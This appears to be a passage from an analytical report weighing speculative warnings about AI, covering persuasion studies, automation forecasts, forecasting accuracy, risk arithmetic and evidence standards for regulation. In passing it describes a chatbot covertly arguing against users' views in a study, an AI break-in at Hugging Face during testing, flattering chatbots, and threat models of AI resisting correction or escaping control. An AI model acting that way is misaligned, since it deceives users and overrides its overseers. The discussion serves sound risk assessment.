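In October 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that he expected AI to be "capable of superhuman persuasion well before it is superhuman at general intelligence". Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues tested a similar claim in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (June 2026). AI systems out-persuaded debate champions and were nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. The donations are especially good evidence because donating means giving up money, while agreeing with an argument in a survey does not.

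Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla reached a seemingly opposite conclusion in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (November 2026). In their experiment with 3,160 people, a chatbot covertly argued against users' views on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. After eight weeks, this had moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, compared with 21 points for a single, openly persuasive conversation.

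Both results can be true because they concern different situations. In an open debate, the AI can concentrate on one question and answer each objection as it arises. A covert persuader has to wait for the subject to come up, and it risks exposing itself if it argues at length. In an earlier experiment with nearly 77,000 British participants, published in 2025, Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI was most persuasive when it packed its replies with factual claims, many of which were wrong. A chatbot can hardly do that unnoticed while helping someone with a recipe, which suggests why the difference between the situations matters.

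AI's effect on a whole population depends on how many people have such conversations as well as on how persuasive the conversations are. Few people choose to talk at length with an AI that is openly designed to change their politics. If 5 per cent of voters had a conversation that moved them 21 points in the same direction, average opinion would shift by about 1 point. That might decide a close vote, but some of the effect would fade, and the other side could use the same tool.

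Altman's prediction about AI's ability to persuade has therefore come true, at least for single conversations, but mass persuasion remains unproven. The covert experiment is reassuring, but it covered only one policy over eight weeks. A chatbot company that nudged hundreds of millions of users for years could have a larger effect, and even a 1-point shift across an entire electorate would matter.

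### Jobs and the 47 per cent

In *The Future of Employment* (2013), Oxford researchers Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne estimated that about 47 per cent of American employment was at high risk of automation by computers, "perhaps over the next decade or two". They wrote, "We make no attempt to estimate how many jobs will actually be automated", but people often repeated the figure as a forecast that nearly half of all workers would lose their jobs.

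"The Future of Employment", a 2013 paper by Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne, estimated that 47 per cent of American workers were in occupations at high risk of automation, meaning a probability above 70 per cent. With the help of machine-learning researchers, Frey and Osborne first judged whether computers could do each of 70 occupations. They then trained a statistical model on those judgements and on official descriptions of the dexterity, creativity and social skill that each occupation required, and used it to estimate a probability of automation for 702 occupations. This method treats everyone with the same job title alike. In 2016 Melanie Arntz and colleagues allowed for differences in the tasks that people with the same title do, and estimated that 9 per cent of workers were at high risk.

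Some of the probabilities look odd now. The model put the chance of automation at 94 per cent for accountants, but only about 4 per cent for writers and 8 per cent for graphic designers. Writing and drawing were among the first things generative AI did well. Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026) reports that Goldman Sachs sees AI weighing on jobs in marketing, graphic design and customer service.

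In May 2025 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs and raise American unemployment to between 10 and 20 per cent within one to five years. HRD America reported in December 2026 that unemployment was 4.0 per cent in November, down from about 7 per cent when Frey and Osborne published. Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026. American employers lay off about 1.7 million people in a typical month, so those were roughly 0.3 per cent of all layoffs in the period.

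These figures could miss the harm if companies are simply hiring fewer people. The Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US estimated in November 2026 that the United States had 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than its pre-pandemic trend implied. They attributed the gap to people employers had never hired and named AI as a possible cause. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (August 2026) found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19 per cent below that of their peers. The Banque de France (October 2026) found a larger fall in permanent hiring of young people in exposed occupations, but no discernible fall in total headcount.

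Canadian data are a reason for caution about blaming AI for the fall in youth hiring. Head Topics reported in November 2026 that Statistics Canada had found no broad evidence that AI had substantially cut hiring, and that youth hiring had also fallen in jobs with little exposure to AI. A weak economy can hurt new workers first, with or without AI. Mass unemployment has not arrived, but the dates given by Amodei and by Frey and Osborne have not passed. A smaller harm to young people looking for office work may well have begun.

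### Forecasts that were too slow and too fast

Warnings about advanced AI often assume that it will improve quickly, and forecasters have tested that assumption. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 80 experts and 89 "superforecasters" (people with unusually good prediction records) made forecasts and tried to change each other's minds. The institute scored the first of these forecasts in 2025.

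The superforecasters and the AI experts both underestimated AI progress. The superforecasters gave a 2.3 per cent chance that AI would reach the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts gave 8.6 per cent. AI reached that standard in July 2025. On the Brier scale, where 1 is the worst possible score, those forecasts score 0.95 and 0.84. On three other tests, of mathematics, general knowledge and reading, the superforecasters gave the actual results probabilities between 7 and 20 per cent, and the experts between 21 and 44 per cent. Four related questions are a small sample, and a single surprise about language models could explain all the errors. But the participants expected too much progress in capturing carbon dioxide from the air, so they were not simply pessimistic about technology.

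*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025, erred in the other direction by predicting progress that was too fast. It describes AI taking over the work of programmers by early 2027 and becoming superintelligent by the end of that year. It predicted that AI agents would score 85 per cent on a standard test of fixing software faults by mid-2025, but the best models scored about 75 per cent that August. When Kokotajlo and his co-author Eli Lifland graded their predictions for 2025, they found that measurable progress had run at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace, while most of their qualitative predictions were on schedule. At that pace, AI would take over programming about a year later than predicted, in early 2028.

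Progress has probably quickened since. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's own research, the process that drives the *AI 2027* scenario. According to Bot Mutiny's summary, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR thinks Anthropic is improving its models at around twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times would not surprise it. METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration. If both figures are right, then without AI's help Anthropic would be improving its models only about 1.2 times as fast as before.

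In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the company's mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. The estimate falls to 1.4 times when METR includes other developers' models. Outsiders can't check most of this, because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative.

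Participants in the 2022 tournament also estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The median was 0.38 per cent among superforecasters and 3 per cent among AI experts. The experts had been less wrong about the pace of progress, but the institute found no clear link between participants' accuracy on the early questions and their worry about extinction.

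## How much weight should a speculative warning about AI get now?

The five older warnings were most accurate about what a technology would be able to do and least accurate about how much harm would follow.

| Warning | Capability | User | Victim | Size | Date | Missed harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter bubbles | Borne out | Borne out: platforms | Open: democracy | Overstated | None given | Hostile posts |
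| Deepfakes | Borne out | Borne out: abusers and fraudsters | Borne out: women. Open: voters | Borne out for sexual images, open for elections | None in the main warning. Alarms about 2018 and 2020 not borne out | Fakes of schoolchildren |
| Algorithmic bias | Borne out | Borne out: employers, courts and public agencies | Borne out: minorities and poor people | Open | None needed: already in use | Invalid sums such as Robodebt's |
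| Genetic privacy | Overstated: most genes predict little | Borne out: life insurers. Overstated: employers | Borne out: people with highly predictive genes | Overstated | None given | Identification through distant cousins |
| Autonomous weapons | Borne out | Borne out: armies. Open: terrorists | Open: civilians | Open | Borne out for the 2015 letter | Civilians hunted with piloted drones |

Genetics is the one case where the technology could do much less than people feared. People predicted the size of the harm correctly only for sexual deepfakes. Most of the warnings didn't specify when the harm would happen, so they provide little evidence of how well anyone can predict timing.

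Narayanan and Kapoor, who studied the election deepfakes of 2024, see a similar pattern in forecasts about AI. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they call the technical predictions in Daniel Kokotajlo's 2021 essay, "What 2026 looks like", "eerily accurate" but think it mostly got the social effects wrong, which Kokotajlo conceded. They add that most observers did not expect AI companions to become popular or chatbots to harm users by flattering them.

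### Features of the claims that held up

A warning might be more accurate if someone has already demonstrated the mechanism it describes, if someone has a motive to use the technology, or if the capability could lead to harm with few human choices in between.

A demonstrated mechanism shows that a harm can happen, but gives little indication of how large it will be. People were already making sexual deepfakes when Chesney and Citron wrote, and that abuse grew enormously. Billings also documented real cases of genetic discrimination, but mass exclusion from jobs and insurance never followed.

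Motive better distinguishes the warnings that came true from the others, if motive means a reason to choose the new technology over existing tools. Deepfake apps gave abusers something they could not easily get before, whereas propagandists and terrorists already had simpler tools. Bias is a partial exception, because an employer who only wants to save time can still discriminate by using software.

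The number of human choices between a technology and its harm also helps explain how past warnings turned out. One person with an app can make a sexual deepfake. A fake can tip an election only if it reaches voters, convinces them and changes their votes in a close race. But human choices protect people only if someone has both a reason and the power to say no. Many officials and judges could have stopped the Dutch benefits scandal, and for years they didn't.

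These features are easy to find once the outcomes are known, and five cases can't show how much weight each deserves. Hansen and Tickner examined just four false alarms and still concluded that each risk is unique. The features are more useful as questions to ask about a warning than as a system for scoring it.

### Starting from a base rate

Someone who knows little about a new warning can start from the base rate, the share of comparable past warnings that proved right, and adjust it for the features of the new one. The adjustment is simplest with odds:

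new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the share of true warnings that have some feature, divided by the share of false warnings that have it. Mazur judged 18 warnings valid and 13 false, so the starting odds that a warning is true are 18:13, a 58 per cent chance. Suppose that 60 per cent of true warnings have a demonstrated mechanism, compared with 30 per cent of false ones. The ratio is then 2, so for a warning with this feature the odds become 36:13 and the chance that it is true rises to about 73 per cent. For a warning without it, the ratio is 40 ÷ 70, and the chance falls to about 44 per cent.

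Those percentages are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones for warnings about AI. The starting odds may not apply to AI, because Mazur's cases were health hazards such as fluoridated water and contraceptive pills, which scientists could study directly, unlike an AI system that does not exist yet. Mazur also counted a warning as valid if the threat to health was real, which is a much weaker claim than saying a disaster will happen.

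Hansen and Tickner's list, with 28 real risks and four false alarms, would instead give a starting chance of 88 per cent, if one ignored all the undecided and other cases. Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, objected that the criteria used in an earlier publication of the same count labelled many highly uncertain risks as "real" although nobody had demonstrated any actual or potential harm. In some cases, Cox argued, the researchers had treated regulators' deliberately cautious assumptions as true values. Choosing between the two lists moves the starting figure by 30 percentage points, twice as much as the adjustment for a demonstrated mechanism.

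In Resources, a reviewer of Mazur's book remarks that odds are not a reliable guide to specific cases. But a base rate is still a useful check on first impressions. Someone who feels 99 per cent sure that a new warning is right, or that it is nonsense, should be able to explain why it is so different from earlier ones.

### Breaking a warning into steps

Suppose someone warns that criminals will use AI agents to black out a large city for a week. Four things have to happen, and each probability below assumes that the earlier steps have already happened:

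- Agents become able to break into the control systems: 0.9.
- A group with access to such agents tries it: 0.6.
- The power company's defences fail: 0.4.
- Engineers can't restore power within a week: 0.5.

The chance of the whole sequence is 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.5 ≈ 0.11. Someone could accept that AI will almost certainly have the capability and still think the blackout unlikely.

If every figure were 0.1 higher, the answer would be 0.21, and if every figure were 0.1 lower, it would be about 0.05. Two reasonable people could therefore differ by a factor of four without disagreeing much about any single step. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop paper, finds that researchers have few methods for assigning probabilities to catastrophic scenarios, and that this makes the scenarios hard to use for setting priorities.

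The calculation also covers only one route to the harm. A hostile government might cause the same blackout, with a probability of 0.08, or an agent might cause it during a badly isolated test, with a probability of 0.05. If the three routes are independent, the chance that at least one of them leads to a blackout is

1 − (0.892 × 0.92 × 0.95) ≈ 0.22

That is twice the original figure. If the same defences would stop all three, the routes are not independent and the total is lower, but still at least 11 per cent, the figure for the most likely route. There may also be routes that nobody has thought of. *Dark Speculation* (2025), a paper on analysing the risks of advanced AI, stresses how hard it is to anticipate every plausible route to an extreme outcome.

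The steps are therefore more useful than the final figure, because they show where people disagree. In 2018, Crootof and Hwang could have agreed that a convincing political deepfake was possible and still disagreed about whether anyone would bother to make one.

### When a warning justifies action

Roache's point that an unlikely harm can still deserve attention does not settle which precautions to take. A precaution is worth its cost if

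probability of harm × share of the loss averted × loss > cost

Suppose a harm has a 5 per cent chance of happening and would do 10,000 units of damage, and a precaution would avert a fifth of that damage. The expected benefit is 0.05 × 0.2 × 10,000 = 100 units. If the precaution has drawbacks equal to 50 units, people should take it, even though the harm will probably never happen.

The share of the damage that a precaution would avert matters as much as the probability of the damage. If the precaution averted only 5 per cent, its expected benefit would be 25 units, less than its cost. The state laws on election deepfakes before 2020 were too narrow to avert much harm, however serious the danger was. Any harm the precaution does, such as the nerve disease that appeared after the swine flu vaccinations of 1976, should also count against it.

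When people can't agree on a probability, they can ask how high it would have to be for a precaution to be worthwhile. In the example, the precaution breaks even at 50 ÷ (0.2 × 10,000), or 2.5 per cent. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, the median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 3 per cent among AI experts and 0.38 per cent among superforecasters. If extinction counted as a loss of 10,000 units, the typical expert should accept the precaution and the typical superforecaster should reject it. If extinction counted as a loss of 100,000 units, both should accept it. Even with a loss of 10,000 units, both could accept a measure that cost 1 unit and averted 5 per cent of the loss, because it would be worthwhile at any probability above 0.2 per cent.

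The formula compares acting now with never acting, but people can often wait, learn more and act later. The case for acting early is stronger when the loss would be irreversible. Australia could refund the money it collected through Robodebt, although it could not undo all the suffering the debts caused. Nobody could put anything right after human extinction. But precautions can also be hard to reverse. A government that gains the power to decide who may build advanced AI might not give it up if the danger turned out to be small.

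In "Big bang, low bar", the philosopher Huw Price (2024) argues that the worse a possible failure is, the less likely it must be before people can safely ignore it. Emergency rooms follow this principle by examining many patients who turn out not to be having a heart attack, so that they miss as few real ones as possible. NASA failed to follow it in 1986, when managers overruled engineers who feared that cold weather would damage the seals on the space shuttle *Challenger*. The shuttle exploded, killing its crew of seven.

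Taken too far, this reasoning would justify almost any precaution. If there is a one in a billion chance of losing a trillion units, a precaution that averts a fifth of the loss has an expected benefit of 200 units. That is more than the earlier precaution offers, although nobody could tell a one in a billion chance from no chance. Anyone whose warning carried too little weight could give it more by imagining a larger loss. Philosophers call this problem "Pascal's mugging", after a story in which an unarmed mugger persuades a man to hand over his wallet by promising him an enormous reward.

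Price replies that people have to rely on the expertise of those who raise the concern, and that the probabilities claimed for an AI disaster are far from tiny. This is a good answer for AI only if those probabilities have some basis. It would also help to require evidence that the harm is more likely than an equally large harm from the precaution. And weak evidence could be enough to investigate a danger, with stronger evidence required before spending a fortune on it.

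### How far ahead is it useful to look?

In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Seth Lazar proposes that ethicists stay within a "technological horizon", the range of possible worlds that people can understand reasonably well from what they know about today's AI and institutions. Ethicists would ask what would follow if AI gained a certain ability, without predicting that it will. For example, a few large companies already control the platforms on which people shop and communicate, so capable AI agents on those platforms would tend to concentrate power further.

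Lazar thinks anticipation is most worthwhile under four conditions:

- Technical progress is rapid.
- The gap between a discovery and its use across society could be short.
- The possible outcomes range from very good to very bad.
- People have ways to influence the outcome in advance.

He believes AI meets them. He also suspects that AI powerful enough to transform every part of society is within the horizon, because today's leading companies will probably build it from systems like the current ones. If he is right, studying such AI now is worthwhile. But a legislator cannot learn how likely an ability is from a claim about what would follow from it.

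Narayanan and Kapoor dispute the second condition in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025). They compare AI to electricity, which changed society profoundly but slowly. Factories needed decades to benefit from electric power because their owners first had to redesign the buildings and reorganise the work. Similarly, 40 per cent of American adults were using generative AI in August 2024, but this use made up only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of all working hours. Lazar answers that many companies already have software that can take a new model, and that an update can reach billions of people overnight.

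Both are right, but about different harms. Grok users produced millions of sexualised images in only a few days because each user could act alone. Mass unemployment would require thousands of companies to change how they work, so a warning about it should have a longer timetable.

Narayanan and Kapoor call a risk "speculative" if nobody yet knows whether the true risk is zero, but research might settle the question. They put catastrophic misalignment, a disaster in which AI acts against its developers' or users' intent, in this category. Their example is an asteroid that astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2 per cent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. Further measurements resolved the uncertainty. Nuclear war is different, because no observation made now could show whether one will happen.

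They also argue that an AI system that ignored its owner's real wishes would fail at minor jobs long before anyone trusted it with important ones. The break-in at Hugging Face is a problem for this argument because it happened during a test, the stage that is supposed to catch such behaviour.

They predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at persuading others to act against their own self-interest. That prediction now looks doubtful too, because AI has since outdone professional canvassers at raising donations. Giving to charity is only a mild sacrifice, so this does not disprove the prediction, but reassurances should be checked as carefully as warnings.

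### How much evidence should governments wait for?

Some politicians and researchers want governments to hold off on costly AI rules until there is strong evidence of harm. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) reply in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* that too high a standard of evidence can prevent anyone from gathering the evidence. Companies choose what to disclose, and some harms are much easier to measure than others. A lack of past accidents can also mislead. The space shuttle *Challenger*, for example, flew nine successful missions before the one that killed its crew.

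The history of hiring software supports requiring disclosure before the harm has been measured. Employers and software companies hold the data on who was rejected, so a government that first waited for a count of unfair rejections might never get one.

Casper and colleagues distinguish rules about what developers may do from rules about how they do it. In the food industry, banning an ingredient is the first type and requiring nutrition labels is the second. Uncertainty can be a good reason to delay a ban, but it is a reason to require labels sooner, because labels produce information. Casper and colleagues list 15 measures that would produce information about AI, including registration of the most advanced systems, independent risk assessments, incident reports and whistleblower protection. By their count, as of February 2025 the European Union had fully adopted nine of the 15 and the United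 States one.

Their historical argument is selective. Tobacco and oil companies did demand more proof in order to delay action, but the warnings they resisted were true. In the case of the swine flu programme, the government might have done better to wait. They also treat the burden of registering AI systems as practically negligible, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor think there are credible concerns that existing rules for high-risk AI are too burdensome. Reports that nobody reads would add to that burden without producing useful evidence.

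Even so, the two sides agree on some policies. Narayanan and Kapoor reject cost-benefit calculations based on guessed probabilities of catastrophe, but they too want incident reporting, whistleblower protection and more transparency. They call such policies "no regret" because each would help whether or not the worst fears are right.

The main dispute is over measures that limit who can have powerful AI. People who fear that a superintelligent system could escape human control may want only a few closely watched developers to build such systems. Narayanan and Kapoor think this would concentrate power and leave many users dependent on the same few models, so a single flaw could affect them all. A measure that would make things worse if the warning were false needs much stronger evidence than a reporting rule does.

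### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

In 2023 *Nature* published an editorial titled "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". Its argument is a version of Nordmann's complaint that ethical concern is scarce, and researchers have since tested part of that complaint.

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) ran three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five news headlines, with short introductions, about AI as a threat to humanity's survival. Others read about present harms such as bias and misinformation, or about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. Everyone then rated how likely various outcomes were and how much they would matter.

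In the first and third experiments, the headlines about extinction raised people's belief that AI could cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently reduce concern about present harms. In the second experiment, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a hint that the headlines had distracted them. This difference just missed statistical significance after correction for multiple tests (P = 0.051), and it did not recur in the larger third experiment. In that experiment, participants in every group thought present harms more likely than existential ones.

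This is good evidence that a few headlines don't make people stop caring about bias or job losses. It doesn't show whether years of such coverage would, or whether governments and charities shift their money in response. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research, makes the same distinction between individuals and institutions. It cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI can leave out documented harms.

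Warnings about extinction may also be a poor way to hold the public's attention. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025), which tested messages on 1,063 people, argues that such warnings have not produced lasting public pressure, and that people worry more when they hear about jobs, relationships and mental health. If this is right, campaigners have a practical reason to talk about present harms even if they worry most about extinction.

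Lazar says the distraction charge is "wrong on every level", but also makes the better point that whether one cause takes attention from another is an empirical question. The federal government responded more slowly to sexual deepfakes than to election fakes, which suggests that institutions can neglect a serious harm while they attend to a more dramatic one, though both harms were already happening. To test the charge for AI, researchers would need to compare budgets, staff and laws over several years.

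### Are past technologies the right comparison?

The five historical cases may be a poor guide to the most serious warnings about AI. They mostly concerned tools that people controlled and harms that society as a whole could recover from. Courts could overturn decisions, companies could fix programs and voters could choose differently next time. An AI system that pursued its own aims might resist correction. Human choices also kept many of the older harms small. A political deepfake, for example, needs a propagandist who wants to use it. That limit could disappear with an autonomous agent, which can take a harmful step that no person wanted.

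The historical record cannot contain a case of human extinction, because nobody would be left to write it down, so the lack of one is weak evidence that the risk is low. This is especially true for a technology that has existed for only a few years.

*AI is not normal technology*, a post on the forum LessWrong, makes a related objection to Narayanan and Kapoor. Even if AI's effects have arrived gradually so far, that does not show that AI is the same kind of technology as electricity and the internet, which did not plan, write software or help to design their successors.

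The 2022 forecasting tournament gives the objection some support. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that superforecasters and subject experts were about equally accurate across the 38 questions that had answers by mid-2025, but the superforecasters did worse on AI. Superforecasters often start from base rates, so the past may have been a worse guide to AI than to other subjects. However, only a few of the questions were about AI.

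If the older cases are a bad comparison for AI, they cannot reassure anyone about it, but that does not mean the danger is high. Someone who discards them has to rely on arguments and direct evidence about AI systems, and loses a check on their own mistakes. Enthusiasts for nanotechnology also thought their subject was unlike anything before it. A claim of novelty is not enough reason to ignore past cases, because people could have made the same claim in defense of every warning that failed.

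Narayanan and Kapoor say that AI risk has no useful reference class, yet they use the history of electricity and computers to predict slow change, which shows how hard it is to avoid comparisons. These positions are mostly compatible, since old technologies may be a good guide to how fast businesses adopt a new one but a bad guide to whether it will escape control. People should therefore choose a comparison for each step of a warning, instead of accepting or rejecting all historical comparisons at once.

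For a warning that AI agents will take control from people, the history of cybercrime is relevant to whether they could break into computers, and the history of industrial accidents is relevant to whether companies would ignore early signs of trouble. There is no close precedent for agents keeping control against determined human opposition. Epidemics and computer worms are partial comparisons, since they spread without anyone's permission but don't make plans. In judging whether agents would keep control, tests of AI systems deserve more weight than history, and any estimate should have a wide range.

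### Questions for a new warning

The European Environment Agency's *Twelve late lessons* (2001) draws on case studies of old hazards whose authors all answered the same four questions. The first two were when a credible scientific warning had appeared and what regulators had done about it. For a new warning about AI, people need questions they can answer before the outcome is known:

- What exactly will happen, to whom, on what scale and by when?
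- Has anyone shown the mechanism at work, and did it happen only in an artificial test?
- Who would want to use AI this way, and what do they use now?
- Who could still stop the harm, and would they have a reason to?
- Which past cases resemble each step, and does the answer change if someone picks different ones?
- What other routes lead to the same harm?
- How much of the harm would the proposed measure avert, and how likely must the harm be to justify the cost?
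- If the warning is wrong, can people undo the measure? If it is right and they wait, can they undo the harm?
- Which victims would not know that AI had harmed them, or would have reason to keep quiet?
- What evidence would change the mind of the person giving the warning, and who holds that evidence?
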